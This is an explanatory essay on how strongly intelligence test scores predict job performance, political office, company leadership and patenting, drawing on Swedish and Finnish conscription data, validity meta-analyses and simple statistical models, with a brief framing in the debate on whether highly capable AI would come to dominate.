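# Intelligence and success in technology compared with management, politics and everyday life

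## What the comparison claims and how it is measured

Intelligence tests predict how well people do in most kinds of work, but better in some kinds than in others. Researchers have compared the test scores of inventors, company directors and politicians with those of everyone else. In the debate about artificial intelligence, some people take the results to mean that high intelligence helps more in technical work than in running companies or countries, so an AI system that is brilliant at science and engineering might still not come to dominate. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel remarked that physicists do not run the world when he made a similar argument in May 2026.

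The claim combines a fact about people with a forecast about machines, and the fact depends on how its terms are measured. "Intelligence" in this research nearly always means a test score. "Success" can mean a patent, a salary or a seat in parliament. Nobody directly measures power in the sense of the ability to get other people and institutions to do what one wants, so researchers count offices and pay instead. "Pays off more" can refer to several different statistics, which can lead to different conclusions even for the same group of people.

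### Test scores and the general factor

A full intelligence test is made up of short tests. There are usually 11 to 17 of them, covering memory, basic mathematics, spatial reasoning and analogies, according to the introduction of *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, which reviews human testing. Test makers combine the results and rescale them so that the average is 100 and one standard deviation (SD), the usual unit of distance from the average, is 15 points. About 16 percent of people score more than one SD above the average (over 115), and about 2 percent score more than two SDs above it (over 130).

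A single number makes sense only because people's scores on the short tests are related to some degree. *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* (Procopio, Keser and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the scores are positively correlated. A correlation, written r, is a number from -1 to 1 that describes how closely two measures move together. At 0 they have no straight-line relationship, and at 1 each can be calculated exactly from the other. Spearman proposed that the correlations between tests had a common source, which psychologists now call the general factor, or g. Standard methods extract one factor from the correlations among many tests, and it accounts for roughly half of the variation in scores.

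How much of the variation in test scores g accounts for depends on which tests are used. In UK Biobank, a large British health study, it accounted for only 38.9 percent of the variation across four tests, which included reaction time and matching pairs of cards. But g isn't just an artefact of those four tests. *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* reports that it also correlated with tests that weren't used to construct it, at 0.41 or more in absolute value.

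Most psychologists now place a layer of broad skills below g. The scheme in *Beyond Simple Averaging* has 16 of them, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), acquired knowledge and visual processing. In *Cognitive abilities*, a thesis on the Swedish army's test, Carlstedt (2000) found that verbal knowledge and visualisation accounted for more of the variation among high scorers than among low scorers. Two people with the same very high score may therefore be good at rather different things.

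A test score also doesn't measure whether someone finishes what they start, gets on with colleagues, stays calm under pressure or wants the job, or what knowledge and contacts they have in a particular trade. Some of these traits are weakly correlated with test scores. The best evidence on the strength of the correlation comes from the Swedish army, which rated both.

### The enlistment data

Few chief executives or members of parliament will take an IQ test for a researcher, and those who agree may not be typical. Researchers can avoid this problem in Sweden and Finland, where the armed forces tested nearly whole generations of young men at military call-up and national registers later recorded which of them filed patents, ran companies or won elections. Several of the most important studies for this comparison use these enlistment data, so they share the same strengths and flaws.

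During the years that matter here, the Swedish test had four parts: inductive reasoning, verbal comprehension, spatial ability (working out how a piece of metal will fold) and technical comprehension (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, *Are CEOs born leaders?*). The army converted the results into a mark from 1 to 9. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) explains that the marks follow a bell curve, with a 5 going to the middle 20 percent of men and a 9 to the top 4 percent, who are more than about 1.75 standard deviations above the average. *Psychosocial Functioning and Intelligence Both Partly Explain Socioeconomic Inequalities in Premature Death* puts a 5 at roughly 96 to 104 on the IQ scale and a 9 at anything over 126. Because everyone above that level gets the same mark, the scale cannot distinguish a capable engineer from an exceptional mathematician.

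The technical part, one of the four, also calls for some caution because it probably favors technical occupations a little in any comparison with politics. Wahlkrantz and Melin (2026), in *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, trace it to the 1960s, when the Swedish forces needed men for new mechanical and technical jobs, so its content is close to engineers' work.

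Coverage is excellent by the standards of social science. *The Swedish military conscription register* (Ludvigsson, Berglind and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the army tested 92 percent of young men in the 1980s and 94 percent in the 1990s. The figure for 1969 to 1979 is 82 percent, partly because most of the records for 1978 are missing for unknown reasons. The men had some reason to try, since better scores led to more rewarding postings and a poor score did not exempt them from service. When the army retested 107 men one to three years later, their two scores correlated at 0.81, according to *How intelligence and emotional control are related to suicidal behavior*. This reliability is good but not perfect, and measurement error makes the test look less predictive than the underlying ability is.

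Each Swedish conscript also had an interview of about 25 minutes with a psychologist. *The Labor Market Returns to Cognitive and Noncognitive Ability* (Lindqvist and Vestman, 2009) gives the fullest account of it. The psychologist had a manual of topics but no fixed questions, and marked the man from 1 to 9 on his ability to cope with military service and, in the extreme case, with war. Willingness to take responsibility, independence, an outgoing character, persistence, emotional stability and initiative all raised the mark, but enthusiasm for the army did not. Economists call the result noncognitive ability. Lindqvist and Vestman concede that the name is a poor one, because most of these traits involve some thinking.

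In their sample, the interview mark and the test score correlate at 0.389, so many men with high test scores did badly in the interview and many with ordinary scores did well. The psychologist saw the test score before the interview, which may have made this correlation higher than the one between the underlying traits, while measurement error in both lowers it. When thirty of the army's psychologists listened to recordings of the same thirty interviews, their marks correlated at 0.85.

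The more serious gap for a question about power is that the interview did not assess ambition or political cunning. Interviewers gave higher scores to men they expected to hold a group together in combat, and they checked for undemocratic values, violent tendencies and trouble accepting authority. The army rated leadership separately, and only for men who scored 5 or more on the cognitive test. That rating has a correlation of 0.88 with the general one.

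Finland's test has three parts, verbal, arithmetic and visuospatial, with 40 multiple-choice questions each. In the visuospatial part, recruits pick the piece that completes a pattern. Recruits take the test in their first two weeks of service. Their average age was 19.9 in *Premorbid Intellectual Functioning in Bipolar Disorder and Schizophrenia* (2005), which covered 195,019 men, or 86 percent of all Finnish men born from 1962 to 1967. *The Social Origins of Inventors* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2017), the main study of Finnish patents, takes its "IQ" from the visuospatial part alone, on the grounds that upbringing and schooling affect it less. Finnish inventors' IQs and Swedish politicians' cognitive scores are therefore related but different measures.

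Early testing has a clear advantage, because a later career cannot raise the score. Schooling could still have affected it, since conscripts aged 18 to 20 have already had different educations. Kuhakoski, Pekkarinen and colleagues examined this in Finland in *Effect of secondary education on cognitive and non-cognitive skills*, using the admission cutoffs of general secondary schools. They concluded that the large skill gaps between men with different schooling result from selection into the schools rather than from the schooling itself.

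We can learn almost nothing about women from these data, because women made up at most 2 percent of those tested in Sweden until 2006. The data also cover only two countries, both rich, stable Nordic democracies. The tests are less well documented than their heavy use suggests. The Danish army's test correlates at 0.82 with the Wechsler scale, a standard clinical IQ test, and the Norwegian one at 0.72. Wahlkrantz and Melin found little about the Finnish test beyond its retest reliability, though their search left out publications in Finnish. They advise caution with findings that rest on any of these tests. Sweden replaced its version in May 2025, and the Swedish Defence University's *Follow-up of the Swedish Enlistment Battery (SEB)* describes plans to examine how well the new one predicts performance. Neither the new test nor this research will help interpret the scores of men who took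 the old tests decades ago.

### Three statistics that people confuse

The claim that intelligence matters a lot for chief executives could mean that cleverer chief executives outperform the others. Researchers test this by correlating test scores within the occupation with a criterion, the measure of success they want the test to predict, such as a supervisor's rating, a salary or company profits. Adams and colleagues found that early-life ability correlates rather weakly with pay and with company size among Swedish chief executives. This is partly because people who have passed through a selective process differ less from one another, which weakens any correlation among them. Researchers often adjust their figures upward to allow for this effect, called range restriction.

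They could also mean that chief executives are cleverer than other people, which is measured by the average score of those who reached the position. The median chief executive of a large Swedish company is in the top 17 percent of men for cognitive ability, equivalent to an IQ of about 114. Members of the Swedish parliament average around 0.84 SD above the population mean in the data of Dal Bó and colleagues, equivalent to an IQ of about 113. A typical member of either group is clearly above average but would not stand out in a university seminar.

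They could also mean that a clever young man is more likely than a dull one to end up running a company. To measure this, researchers need the chance of reaching the position at each intelligence score, which requires data on people who didn't reach it as well as those who did. Aghion and colleagues have such data for patents. In their data, Finnish men at the very top of the IQ distribution were five to six times as likely to become inventors as men in the middle.

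Comparing the fivefold advantage for inventors directly with the 13 points for politicians can't show whether invention rewards intelligence more. The first figure is a ratio of chances and the second is a group average, and both depend on how rare the position is as well as on how much ability counts. The low correlation among chief executives is also consistent with their high average, because ability might help a great deal in getting the job and very little in being paid more than other chief executives.

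### What a correlation of 0.2 or 0.5 implies

A simple model connects the three statistics. Suppose that ability and success both follow a bell curve (the normal distribution), with each measured in SDs from its average, and that the correlation between them in the whole population is r. Then

success = r × ability + √(1 − r²) × everything else

where "everything else" is drive, luck, health, connections and whatever other influences have no relation to ability. It follows a bell curve of its own.

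A person with an IQ of 130 is 2 SD above average in ability. If the correlation r between ability and success is 0.2, this person's expected success is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 SD above average, and actual outcomes vary around that with an SD of 0.98. The top 1 percent for success begins at 2.33 SD above average. To reach it, the person needs everything else that affects success to be (2.33 − 0.4) / 0.98, or about 1.97 SD above average, which happens about 2.5 percent of the time. If r is 0.5, expected success rises to 1.0 SD above average and the SD of outcomes falls to 0.87. Everything else then needs to be about 1.53 SD above average, and the chance rises to about 6 percent.

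The same model also gives an estimate of ability from success. The most successful 1 percent of people average 2.67 SD above the mean in success. Multiplying that by r gives their average ability, which is about 0.5 SD above the mean if r is 0.2 and 1.3 SD if r is 0.5.

| In the model | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the top 1 percent for success, average ability | 0.9% | 0.4% |
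| Chance of reaching it, ability 2 SD above average | 2.5% | 6% |
| Average IQ of the top 1 percent for success | 108 | 120 |
| Share of the top 1 percent with an IQ over 130 | 7% | 22% |
| Share of the top 1 percent with below-average ability | 29% | 6% |

If r is 0.5, which is a strong relationship for social science, someone with an IQ of 130 is about seventeen times as likely to reach the top 1 percent as someone of average ability. Yet nearly four in five of the people who get there have an IQ below 130, because there are so many more people of moderately high ability, and some of them succeed through luck and other traits. If r is 0.2, someone with an IQ of 130 is still nearly three times as likely to reach the top 1 percent, but this advantage would be hard to notice by looking at the people who get there.

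The effect is stronger at the extremes. *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2015) illustrates this with basketball. Height helps, but many thousands of American men are taller than the average professional player and do not play professionally. The paper explains that when two correlated traits are plotted against each other, the points form an ellipse with a rounded end, so the person who ranks highest on one trait seldom ranks highest on the other. In the model, the most successful person in a million would have an expected IQ of about 136 if r is 0.5 and about 115 if r is 0.2, while the most intelligent person in the million would have an IQ above 170. The fact that presidents and billionaires fall short of 170 is therefore very weak evidence about whether intelligence helped them.

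Averages are also hard to compare between positions that differ in selectivity, meaning the share of the population that reaches them. Suppose the people in a position average 1 SD above the population mean in ability. If one person in ten reaches that position, the model implies a correlation of about 0.57. If one in a thousand does, the same average implies a correlation of only 0.30. The members of a parliament and a profession can therefore be equally able on average even though ability matters much less for getting into parliament.

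The model is a simplification and won't fit real careers in every respect. Patents and elections are yes-or-no outcomes, so the continuous "success" behind them is an assumption. The model also has no minimum requirement, so the chance of success falls smoothly as ability falls, without ever reaching zero. Adams and colleagues suggest that a favourable mix of traits may be necessary, though not sufficient, for becoming a chief executive, which would mean some sort of minimum. An average score can't show whether one exists, so one has to look at the chance of reaching the position among men with low scores.

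## Test scores and performance on the job

Psychologists have studied for about a century whether people with higher test scores do better than their colleagues in the same job, mostly to find out whether employers should use tests when they hire. They usually measure performance by a supervisor's rating, and they call the correlation between ratings and test scores the test's validity. This correlation does not measure who gets the job or how much influence the job carries.

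The best-known estimate of the correlation between intelligence test scores and job performance is 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter that covered 85 years of research. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), lowered it to 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023), a meta-analysis (a pooling of many studies) that Sackett co-wrote, put it at 0.22, using data from this century. The average correlation across its 153 samples, which included 40,740 people, was 0.16 before any correction.

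These differences in correlation are large enough to matter. If test scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, someone who scores 2 standard deviations above the average applicant has an 88 percent chance of outperforming that average applicant on the job when the correlation is 0.51. The chance is 74 percent when the correlation is 0.31 and 67 percent when it is 0.22.

### How the corrections work

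Nobody observed a correlation of 0.51, 0.31 or 0.22. All three are corrected correlations, and much of the argument is about the corrections.

One of them deals with unreliable ratings. Two supervisors who rate the same employee often disagree, and the correlation between their ratings averages about 0.52 in the meta-analyses that Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, review. Random disagreement weakens any correlation with the ratings. To estimate what a perfectly reliable rating would show, researchers divide by the square root of the reliability:

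corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of the criterion)

Correcting for a reliability of 0.60, which Hunter assumed and Sackett and colleagues prefer, raises every correlation by 29 percent, compared with 39 percent for a reliability of 0.52.

The other correction deals with range restriction, which arises here because employers want to know how well a test would sort applicants, while most studies can only compare people who already have the job. The standard formula is

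corrected r = U × r / √(1 + (U² − 1) × r²)

where U is the SD of test scores among applicants divided by the SD among the employees in the study. If both groups vary equally, U is 1 and the correlation stays the same. The formula assumes that the employer hired on the test scores themselves, and that performance rises with ability in a straight line.

Here is what happens to the observed 0.16 under different assumptions, with the correction for reliability applied first, as is usual:

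| Assumed reliability of the ratings | No range restriction | U = 1.06 | U = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

The value of 1.5 comes from Hunter in 1983, and Sackett's group calculated 1.06 for a later set of similar studies. Together, the choices of value and reliability can nearly double the result.

None of the cells comes close to 0.51, though, because the observed correlations in the recent data are also lower than the 0.28 Schmidt and Hunter started from. With Hunter's assumptions (0.60 and 1.5), the recent data would give 0.30. By that estimate, about 0.2 of the fall from 0.51 to 0.22 comes from lower observed correlations and a little under 0.1 from milder corrections.

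### Why Sackett's group rejected 0.51

Schmidt and Hunter took their figure of 0.51 from Hunter's analysis of the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), which American state employment offices used to match jobseekers with jobs. In jobs of medium complexity, the observed correlation between test scores and performance ratings averaged 0.28. Correcting for unreliable ratings raised it to 0.36, and correcting for range restriction raised that by 42 percent, to 0.51.

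Hunter didn't have the spread of scores among applicants for each job, so he used the standard deviation (SD) of employees pooled from all the jobs. This was about 1.5 times the SD within a typical study.

Sackett and colleagues argue that hiring could not have narrowed the range so much. About 80 percent of the GATB studies were concurrent, meaning that researchers tested people who already had the job. In the others, by their account, the employers never saw the scores. Hiring could then restrict the range only indirectly, by way of an interview or some other method that happened to correlate with the test. If the applicants' SD is 1, the SD among the people hired is

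√(1 − c² × (1 − s²))

where c is the correlation between the hiring method and the test, and s is the SD of the hired people's scores on the hiring method. An employer who takes the top 30 percent of applicants on some method gets an s of about 0.52. If the method is the test itself, c is 1, the SD of test scores also falls to 0.52, and U is about 1.9. But the highest correlation that Sackett and colleagues could find between an ability test and another common hiring method was about 0.5. At that value the SD falls only to 0.90 and U is 1.1.

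In Hunter's data the SD had fallen to 0.67. Sackett and colleagues calculate that a drop this large would require an employer to reject 95 percent of applicants using a hiring method that correlates at 0.8 with the test, or somewhat more than half using one that correlates at 0.9. They find it implausible that nearly all the firms in the database hired this way.

Other meta-analyses had similar problems. A 2003 review of European studies used a U of 1.61 to raise an observed correlation of 0.29 to 0.62. Information on restriction was available for only 17 percent of its studies, and 78 percent of the studies had tested current employees. For about half of the studies behind the 1.61, the review inferred the restriction from the share of applicants hired, which assumes that employers selected on the test alone. Sackett's group used data from 174 American colleges to show how misleading this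 can be. The colleges' admission rates would imply a U of 1.54 for scores on the SAT, the admissions test, but the actual U was 1.2.

Sackett and colleagues did not correct for range restriction where they had no trustworthy figure for it. Their 0.31 is an average, weighted by sample size, of an older GATB set (0.32), a newer one (0.27), the European studies (0.40) and a smaller British set (0.28). They accept that it may be slightly too low, and give 0.34 to 0.36 as the highest plausible values after allowing for indirect restriction. Practitioners seem to have been relieved, as Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that several had never managed to match the older figures in their own companies and had wondered what they were doing wrong.

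### The replies

Some of the field's best-known researchers think the new estimate is badly wrong. In *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, Ones and Viswesvaran (2023) object that Sackett's group reasoned about how much range restriction to expect, although the GATB manual reports the actual spread of scores in every sample. That spread was narrow, and they argue that the correction is the same whatever the cause. Scores can narrow because employers dismiss weak staff and promote strong ones, good candidates take other offers, and people drift into work that suits them. Ones and Viswesvaran also dispute the group's account of hiring, citing a National Academy of Sciences review which held that employers had screened applicants with the GATB or another predictor.

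Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, adds that employers select on cognitive ability even without testing for it, because they consider education and interviews, which both correlate with ability.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, disputed the conditions in the calculation. They argued that a correlation of 0.9 between the hiring method and ability is not implausible, and that many employers hire three in ten applicants or fewer. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) replied in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* that such cases exist but are unlikely to make up most of the studies, and that they favour a correction whenever the necessary data are available.

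Ones and Viswesvaran are right that measured spreads should count for more than arguments about what is plausible, and the measured spreads favour a fairly small correction. In *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues applied Hunter's method to raw data from the newer GATB studies, which cover about as many people as Hunter's. They then took 10 percent off the pooled SD, because applicants for a single job vary less than the whole workforce. The estimated SD for applicants was only 6 percent larger than the employees' SD. Salgado and Moscoso had also gone back to the technical reports behind Hunter's own studies and found that the employees' SD was 0.77 of the pooled SD, where Hunter had 0.67. Taking the same 10 percent off the pooled SD raises 0.77 to 0.86.

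Ones and Viswesvaran would accept the 10 percent reduction as an improvement on making no correction. It changes Hunter's figure from 0.67 to 0.74. The older GATB studies have an observed correlation of 0.25 across all jobs. With a reliability of 0.60, the two formulas correct this to 0.42 if the SD fell to 0.74, and to 0.37 if it fell to 0.86. For the newer studies, an observed correlation of 0.21 and a U of 1.06 give 0.29. The gap between the two camps is therefore smaller than the gap between 0.31 and 0.51, and an average between 0.3 and 0.4 seems the most defensible for the twentieth century.

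The critics' preferred figures are higher than this because they rely on a further correction, known as Case IV, for selection on something that nobody measured. According to Salgado and Moscoso, this correction raised Hunter's estimates by about another 20 percent. *Revisiting Case IV* points out that the method assumes, with no way to test it, that among people of equal ability, whatever else the employer selected on is unrelated to performance. That assumption fails if the employer is good at spotting hard workers. Oh and colleagues think that the figures from Sackett's group are too low because the group used Case IV for its own upper limits.

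Some psychologists would reject the corrected figures. Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, calls their use in hiring a dubious practice. This seems too strict for estimating how much ability matters, since ratings are unreliable and ignoring that makes the estimate too low. But *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* also questions the quality of the original studies and of simple ratings as a measure of work, and no formula can fix those problems.

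The lower figure for this century has its own critics. Ones and Viswesvaran suspected that, once psychologists had agreed that ability tests work, the studies still being published were mostly those that found otherwise or were meant to promote a rival predictor. Sackett's group checked this in the growing database. The correlations for ability were similar whether a study found an advantage for a new predictor, tested for one and found none, or didn't test for one. Results from consultants also did not differ significantly from those in the searchable literature. This answers most of the objection, although the group called the check preliminary. Six of the critics continued the argument together in Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

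### Complex jobs and technical jobs

Hunter sorted the GATB jobs into five levels of complexity and found that ability predicted performance better in the more complex ones. For comparing kinds of work, this pattern matters more than an average over all jobs. The observed and fully corrected figures below come from Ones and Viswesvaran, and the middle column corrects only for unreliable ratings, assuming a reliability of 0.60.

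| Kind of job | Studies | Observed | Corrected for ratings only | With Hunter's range correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and managerial | 36 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Complex setting-up work | 17 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Technician and skilled | 151 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Semiskilled | 201 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Unskilled | 20 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The observed correlations between test scores and job performance already rise with job complexity, so the pattern remains without Hunter's range correction. The true increase may be steeper. Sackett and colleagues cite evidence that supervisors agree less about people in complex jobs, with an average reliability of 0.48 compared with 0.60 in simple ones. Correcting for reliability with those two values raises the correlation for professional and managerial jobs to 0.46 and leaves the one for unskilled jobs at 0.17.

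Kulikowski objects that Sackett's group ignored all this when it compared a figure for jobs of every level with Schmidt and Hunter's figure for jobs of medium complexity. The objection is fair, but the difference in job level explains little of the drop, because including every job in the older GATB studies only lowers the observed correlation from 0.28 to 0.25. The difference matters far more to anyone who wants to apply 0.31 or 0.22 to engineers. Across the settings in *A Contemporary Look*, the corrected correlations have a standard deviation of 0.11, so values above 0.35 in some jobs would not be surprising.

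Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability’s demise are the next red herring*, find it paradoxical that estimates of the correlation keep falling even though work has become more complex since the 1970s, which should have strengthened it. Sackett's group replies that jobs have also come to involve more teamwork. If supervisors now give more weight to how people get on with others, which ability predicts poorly, the correlation with overall ratings can fall even as the work becomes more mentally demanding. Both explanations are plausible, and the averages aren't enough to show which is right.

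Technical jobs do not stand out in Hunter's data. Setting up complex machinery, the most technical category in the table, has the same observed correlation as professional and managerial work. This is weak evidence that technical and managerial jobs are alike, because only 17 studies cover setting-up work and the other category mixes professionals with managers. But the data do not support the idea that ability matters more to a technician than to a manager.

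In 1980 Schmidt, Gast-Rosenberg and Hunter pooled studies of a programming aptitude test and estimated its correlation with job proficiency at about 0.7 after corrections, well above the figure for most jobs. Sackett's group later criticised this kind of correction. If the correction for range restriction was as large as Hunter's for the General Aptitude Test Battery, removing it would lower the correlation to about 0.55. Programming would still be one of the jobs in which test scores matter most, though a test designed for one occupation may predict performance in it better than a general test does.

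Specific abilities could matter in other technical jobs too. Nye, Ma and Wee (2022), in *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, found that the narrow abilities least correlated with g improved predictions of how well people perform in their tasks and in training. A single general score therefore leaves out some of the useful information employers can get from cognitive tests.

### Ratings and hands-on tests

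Nearly all of these figures are based on supervisors' opinions of their staff. The armed forces have tried other measures, because they can order people to spend a day taking apart equipment in front of an examiner. The most famous example is the US Army's Project A. According to Cucina and Hayes, general ability correlated at 0.65 with soldiers' general proficiency and at 0.63 with their proficiency in the technical core of their jobs, but at only 0.15 with a measure drawn from ratings by supervisors and peers. All three figures are corrected for range restriction. The uncorrected correlations for the two proficiency measures are 0.47 and 0.43.

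The gap between 0.65 and 0.15 exaggerates how much better test scores predict doing a job well than impressing a supervisor. The proficiency scores behind the 0.65 combined hands-on tests and ratings with written tests of job knowledge, and people who do well on one written test tend to do well on another. The 0.15 applies only to a "method factor", the part that ratings share because they are ratings, and not to the ratings as a whole.

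Cucina and Hayes draw a fairer comparison from other data of Hunter's. Corrected for unreliable measurement but not for range restriction, ability correlated at 0.49 with hands-on tests and 0.27 with supervisors' ratings. The gap was wider for tests of quantitative reasoning, which even before correction correlated at 0.47 with simulations of the work and 0.20 with ratings. The simulations and ratings correlated with each other at only about 0.20, so they can hardly measure the same thing.

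Part of the advantage of objective measures is that they can be more precise. Salgado and Moscoso cite research in which one week of output records had a reliability of 0.55, four weeks 0.83 and thirty weeks 0.97. Suppose the true correlation between ability and performance is 0.5 in each of two jobs. A study of one job using thirty weeks of output would show a correlation of 0.49, and a study of the other using ratings with a reliability of 0.52 would show 0.36. Anyone who compared these results without correcting for unreliability would wrongly conclude that ability mattered more in the job with the output records.

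A likely reason for the gap between 0.49 and 0.27 is that a hands-on test measures what people can do when they try, while a rating reflects what they do from day to day, including whether they turn up on time and help their colleagues. Precision can't explain the gap, because both figures are already corrected for it. Sackett's group accepts that ability probably predicts training and specific technical tasks better than it predicts overall ratings. Cucina and Hayes doubt that hands-on tests measure only peak effort, because personality correlated at about 0.25 with both kinds of proficiency in Project A. They attribute more of the gap to problems with the ratings, namely bias and supervisors who seldom see the work.

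Low correlations between test scores and supervisors' ratings reflect more than poor measurement. Cooperation is part of most jobs, and a boss's good opinion helps people get promoted whether or not they deserve it. Correlations with hands-on measures of performance are the better guide to technical output, but ratings may be more relevant to power, which depends on what other people think and do.

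Ability also seems to matter about as much after people have learned the job. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2024), in *The Validity of General Cognitive Ability Predicting Job-Specific Performance Is Stable*, examined 10,088 people in 31 military occupations. Scores on the military entrance test correlated with people's performance in their own jobs about as strongly among experienced personnel as among newer ones.

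Technical work probably looks more dependent on intelligence than it is, partly because it is easier to score. Even aiming a handgun at a stationary target, which depends mostly on physical coordination, correlated at 0.27 with reasoning ability among 14,892 people in the research that Cucina and Hayes describe. That is higher than the 0.22 for overall job performance this century. When supervisors rate performance in every job, ability predicts it equally well in setting up machinery and in professional and managerial work. Replacing ratings with hands-on tests adds 0.22 to the correlation, almost as much as moving from unskilled to professional work does in Hunter's data (0.24, with the same correction). A study that scored engineers on whether their machines worked, and managers on what their bosses thought of them, would probably find a higher correlation for engineers even if ability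 mattered equally in both jobs.

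## Who becomes an inventor

Patent records don't depend on a boss's opinion of an employee, so they avoid the main problem with supervisors' ratings. Aghion and colleagues used patents to compare technical achievement with two other demanding careers, medicine and law. Their study is unusually useful for comparing kinds of work because it used the same group of men and the same test for all three.

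### Linking test scores to patents

Finland gives every resident an identity number, which allowed the researchers to link a man's army test to his education and to his parents' income, schooling and occupations. Patents don't carry these numbers, so a civil servant at Statistics Finland matched patents to people using various combinations of name, employer, address and year, and found the inventor for about 90 percent of the patents. The final sample has 352,668 men born from 1961 to 1984. By 2012, European Patent Office records listed 4,754 of them (1.35 percent) as inventors.

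The statistical model adds up the contributions of different characteristics:

chance of inventing = constant + ability + father's background + mother's background + other controls + error

Each coefficient is the number of percentage points that a characteristic adds to a man's chance of becoming an inventor, with everything else in the equation held constant. Ability is measured by which tenth of the visuospatial test scores the man falls in, with the top tenth split in two. The parents' background covers income, occupational status, level of education and whether that education was technical. The other controls are the man's age, region, type of area and mother tongue, and the decades in which his parents were born.

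Aghion and colleagues also report how inventors and other men were spread across the ability bands, so one can calculate the chance of inventing in each band without controlling for other factors. The table compares this with the chance predicted by the bell-curve model if ability and inventive success correlate at 0.3.

| Visuospatial score | Share of all inventors | Chance of inventing | Chance in the model, r = 0.3 | Difference from fifth tenth, with controls |
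|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | −0.4 points |
| Fourth tenth | 4.2% | 0.6% | 0.7% | −0.2 |
| Fifth tenth | 5.7% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0 |
| Seventh tenth | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.4% | +0.4 |
| Ninth tenth | 18.4% | 2.5% | 2.3% | +1.5 |
| 91st to 95th percentile | 14.1% | 3.6% | 3.1% | +2.4 |
| Top 5 percent | 18.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% | +3.5 |

(The paper's text names the fourth tenth as the comparison group, but its tables give that group a coefficient of its own and leave out the fifth.)

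After controlling for family background, age and region, a man in the top 5 percent for ability is 3.5 percentage points more likely to become an inventor than a man just below the middle. Without those controls the gap is 4.1 points, so they account for only about a seventh of it. The gap by father's income shrinks much more. Having a father in the top 5 percent for income rather than the bottom fifth adds 2.5 points when the equation includes only parental income and the basic controls, but only 0.7 points when it also includes the parents' status and education and the son's own ability.

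The model produces nearly the same curve from a single moderate correlation, so the steep rise at the top doesn't necessarily mean that invention needs exceptional minds. Equal percentile bands cover a wider range of intelligence at the extremes than in the middle. The average man in the top 5 percent is about 2.1 SD above the mean and the average man in the next 5 percent is about 1.4 SD above it, a wider gap than between the averages of the fifth and seventh deciles. The top band also includes everyone with an IQ above about 125, so finding out whether the chance of becoming an inventor keeps rising beyond that requires other evidence, such as studies of patents among mathematically gifted children.

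There is no sign of a minimum score either. About 65 of the inventors were in the lowest tenth, and one inventor in six scored below the median, though some of these men may have scored below their ability on the day. If scores follow a bell curve, the average inventor was about 0.84 SD above the mean, or an IQ of 113. Swedish members of parliament have almost the same average on a different test, but seats in parliament are much rarer than patents.

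### Inventors, doctors and lawyers

Aghion and colleagues ran the same regression with a medical or law degree as the outcome. Because these degrees are rarer than patents, the table gives each effect as a percentage of the average man's chance.

| | Inventor | Medical degree | Law degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all men | 1.35% | 0.48% | 0.49% |
| Top 5 percent for ability, against the fifth tenth | +260% | +120% | −20% (could be zero) |
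| Father with a non-technical master's degree, against basic schooling | +65% | +280% | +360% |
| Father in the top 5 percent for income, against the bottom fifth | +55% | +160% | +180% |
| Ability's share of the explained variation | 66% | 8% | 5% |
| Parents' education's share | 16% | 40% | 53% |
| Total variation explained | 1.7% | 1.8% | 1.3% |

The curve for lawyers rises up to the ninth decile of scores and then falls, so men in the top 5 percent were no more likely to study law than men near the middle. On VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, the group used the coefficients to estimate what would happen if every man scored in the top decile. The chance of becoming an inventor would rise by 183 percent and the chance of becoming a doctor by 86 percent, while the chance of becoming a lawyer would not change. These figures are best read as a restatement of the coefficients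 rather than a forecast, because medical schools have a limited number of places.

The 66 percent should be read together with the last row of the table. The whole model explains 1.7 percent of the variation in who becomes an inventor. Ability's own contribution is 0.8 percent, which is 66 percent of the 1.2 percent total for all the separate contributions. Nobody could use these variables to pick out future inventors with any confidence, since 95 percent of the men in the top band never appeared on a patent.

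But the 0.8 percent also makes ability look weaker than it is. Only one man in 74 succeeds, so even a strong influence can explain only a little of the variation in who does. The ability bands alone account for about 1.1 percent of the variation in whether a man succeeds. The correlation of 0.3 that fits the same data would mean that ability accounts for 9 percent of the variation in underlying inventive success. The 9 percent figure is the better guide to how much ability matters, though it depends on the bell-curve assumption.

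Rarity also distorts the comparison between careers. If ability raised everyone's chances by the same proportion in all three careers, it would still explain nearly three times as much variation for inventors as for doctors, because inventors are more common. The actual difference is about tenfold. The first ability figure in the table, 260 percent for inventors and 120 percent for doctors, gives a fairer idea of the gap.

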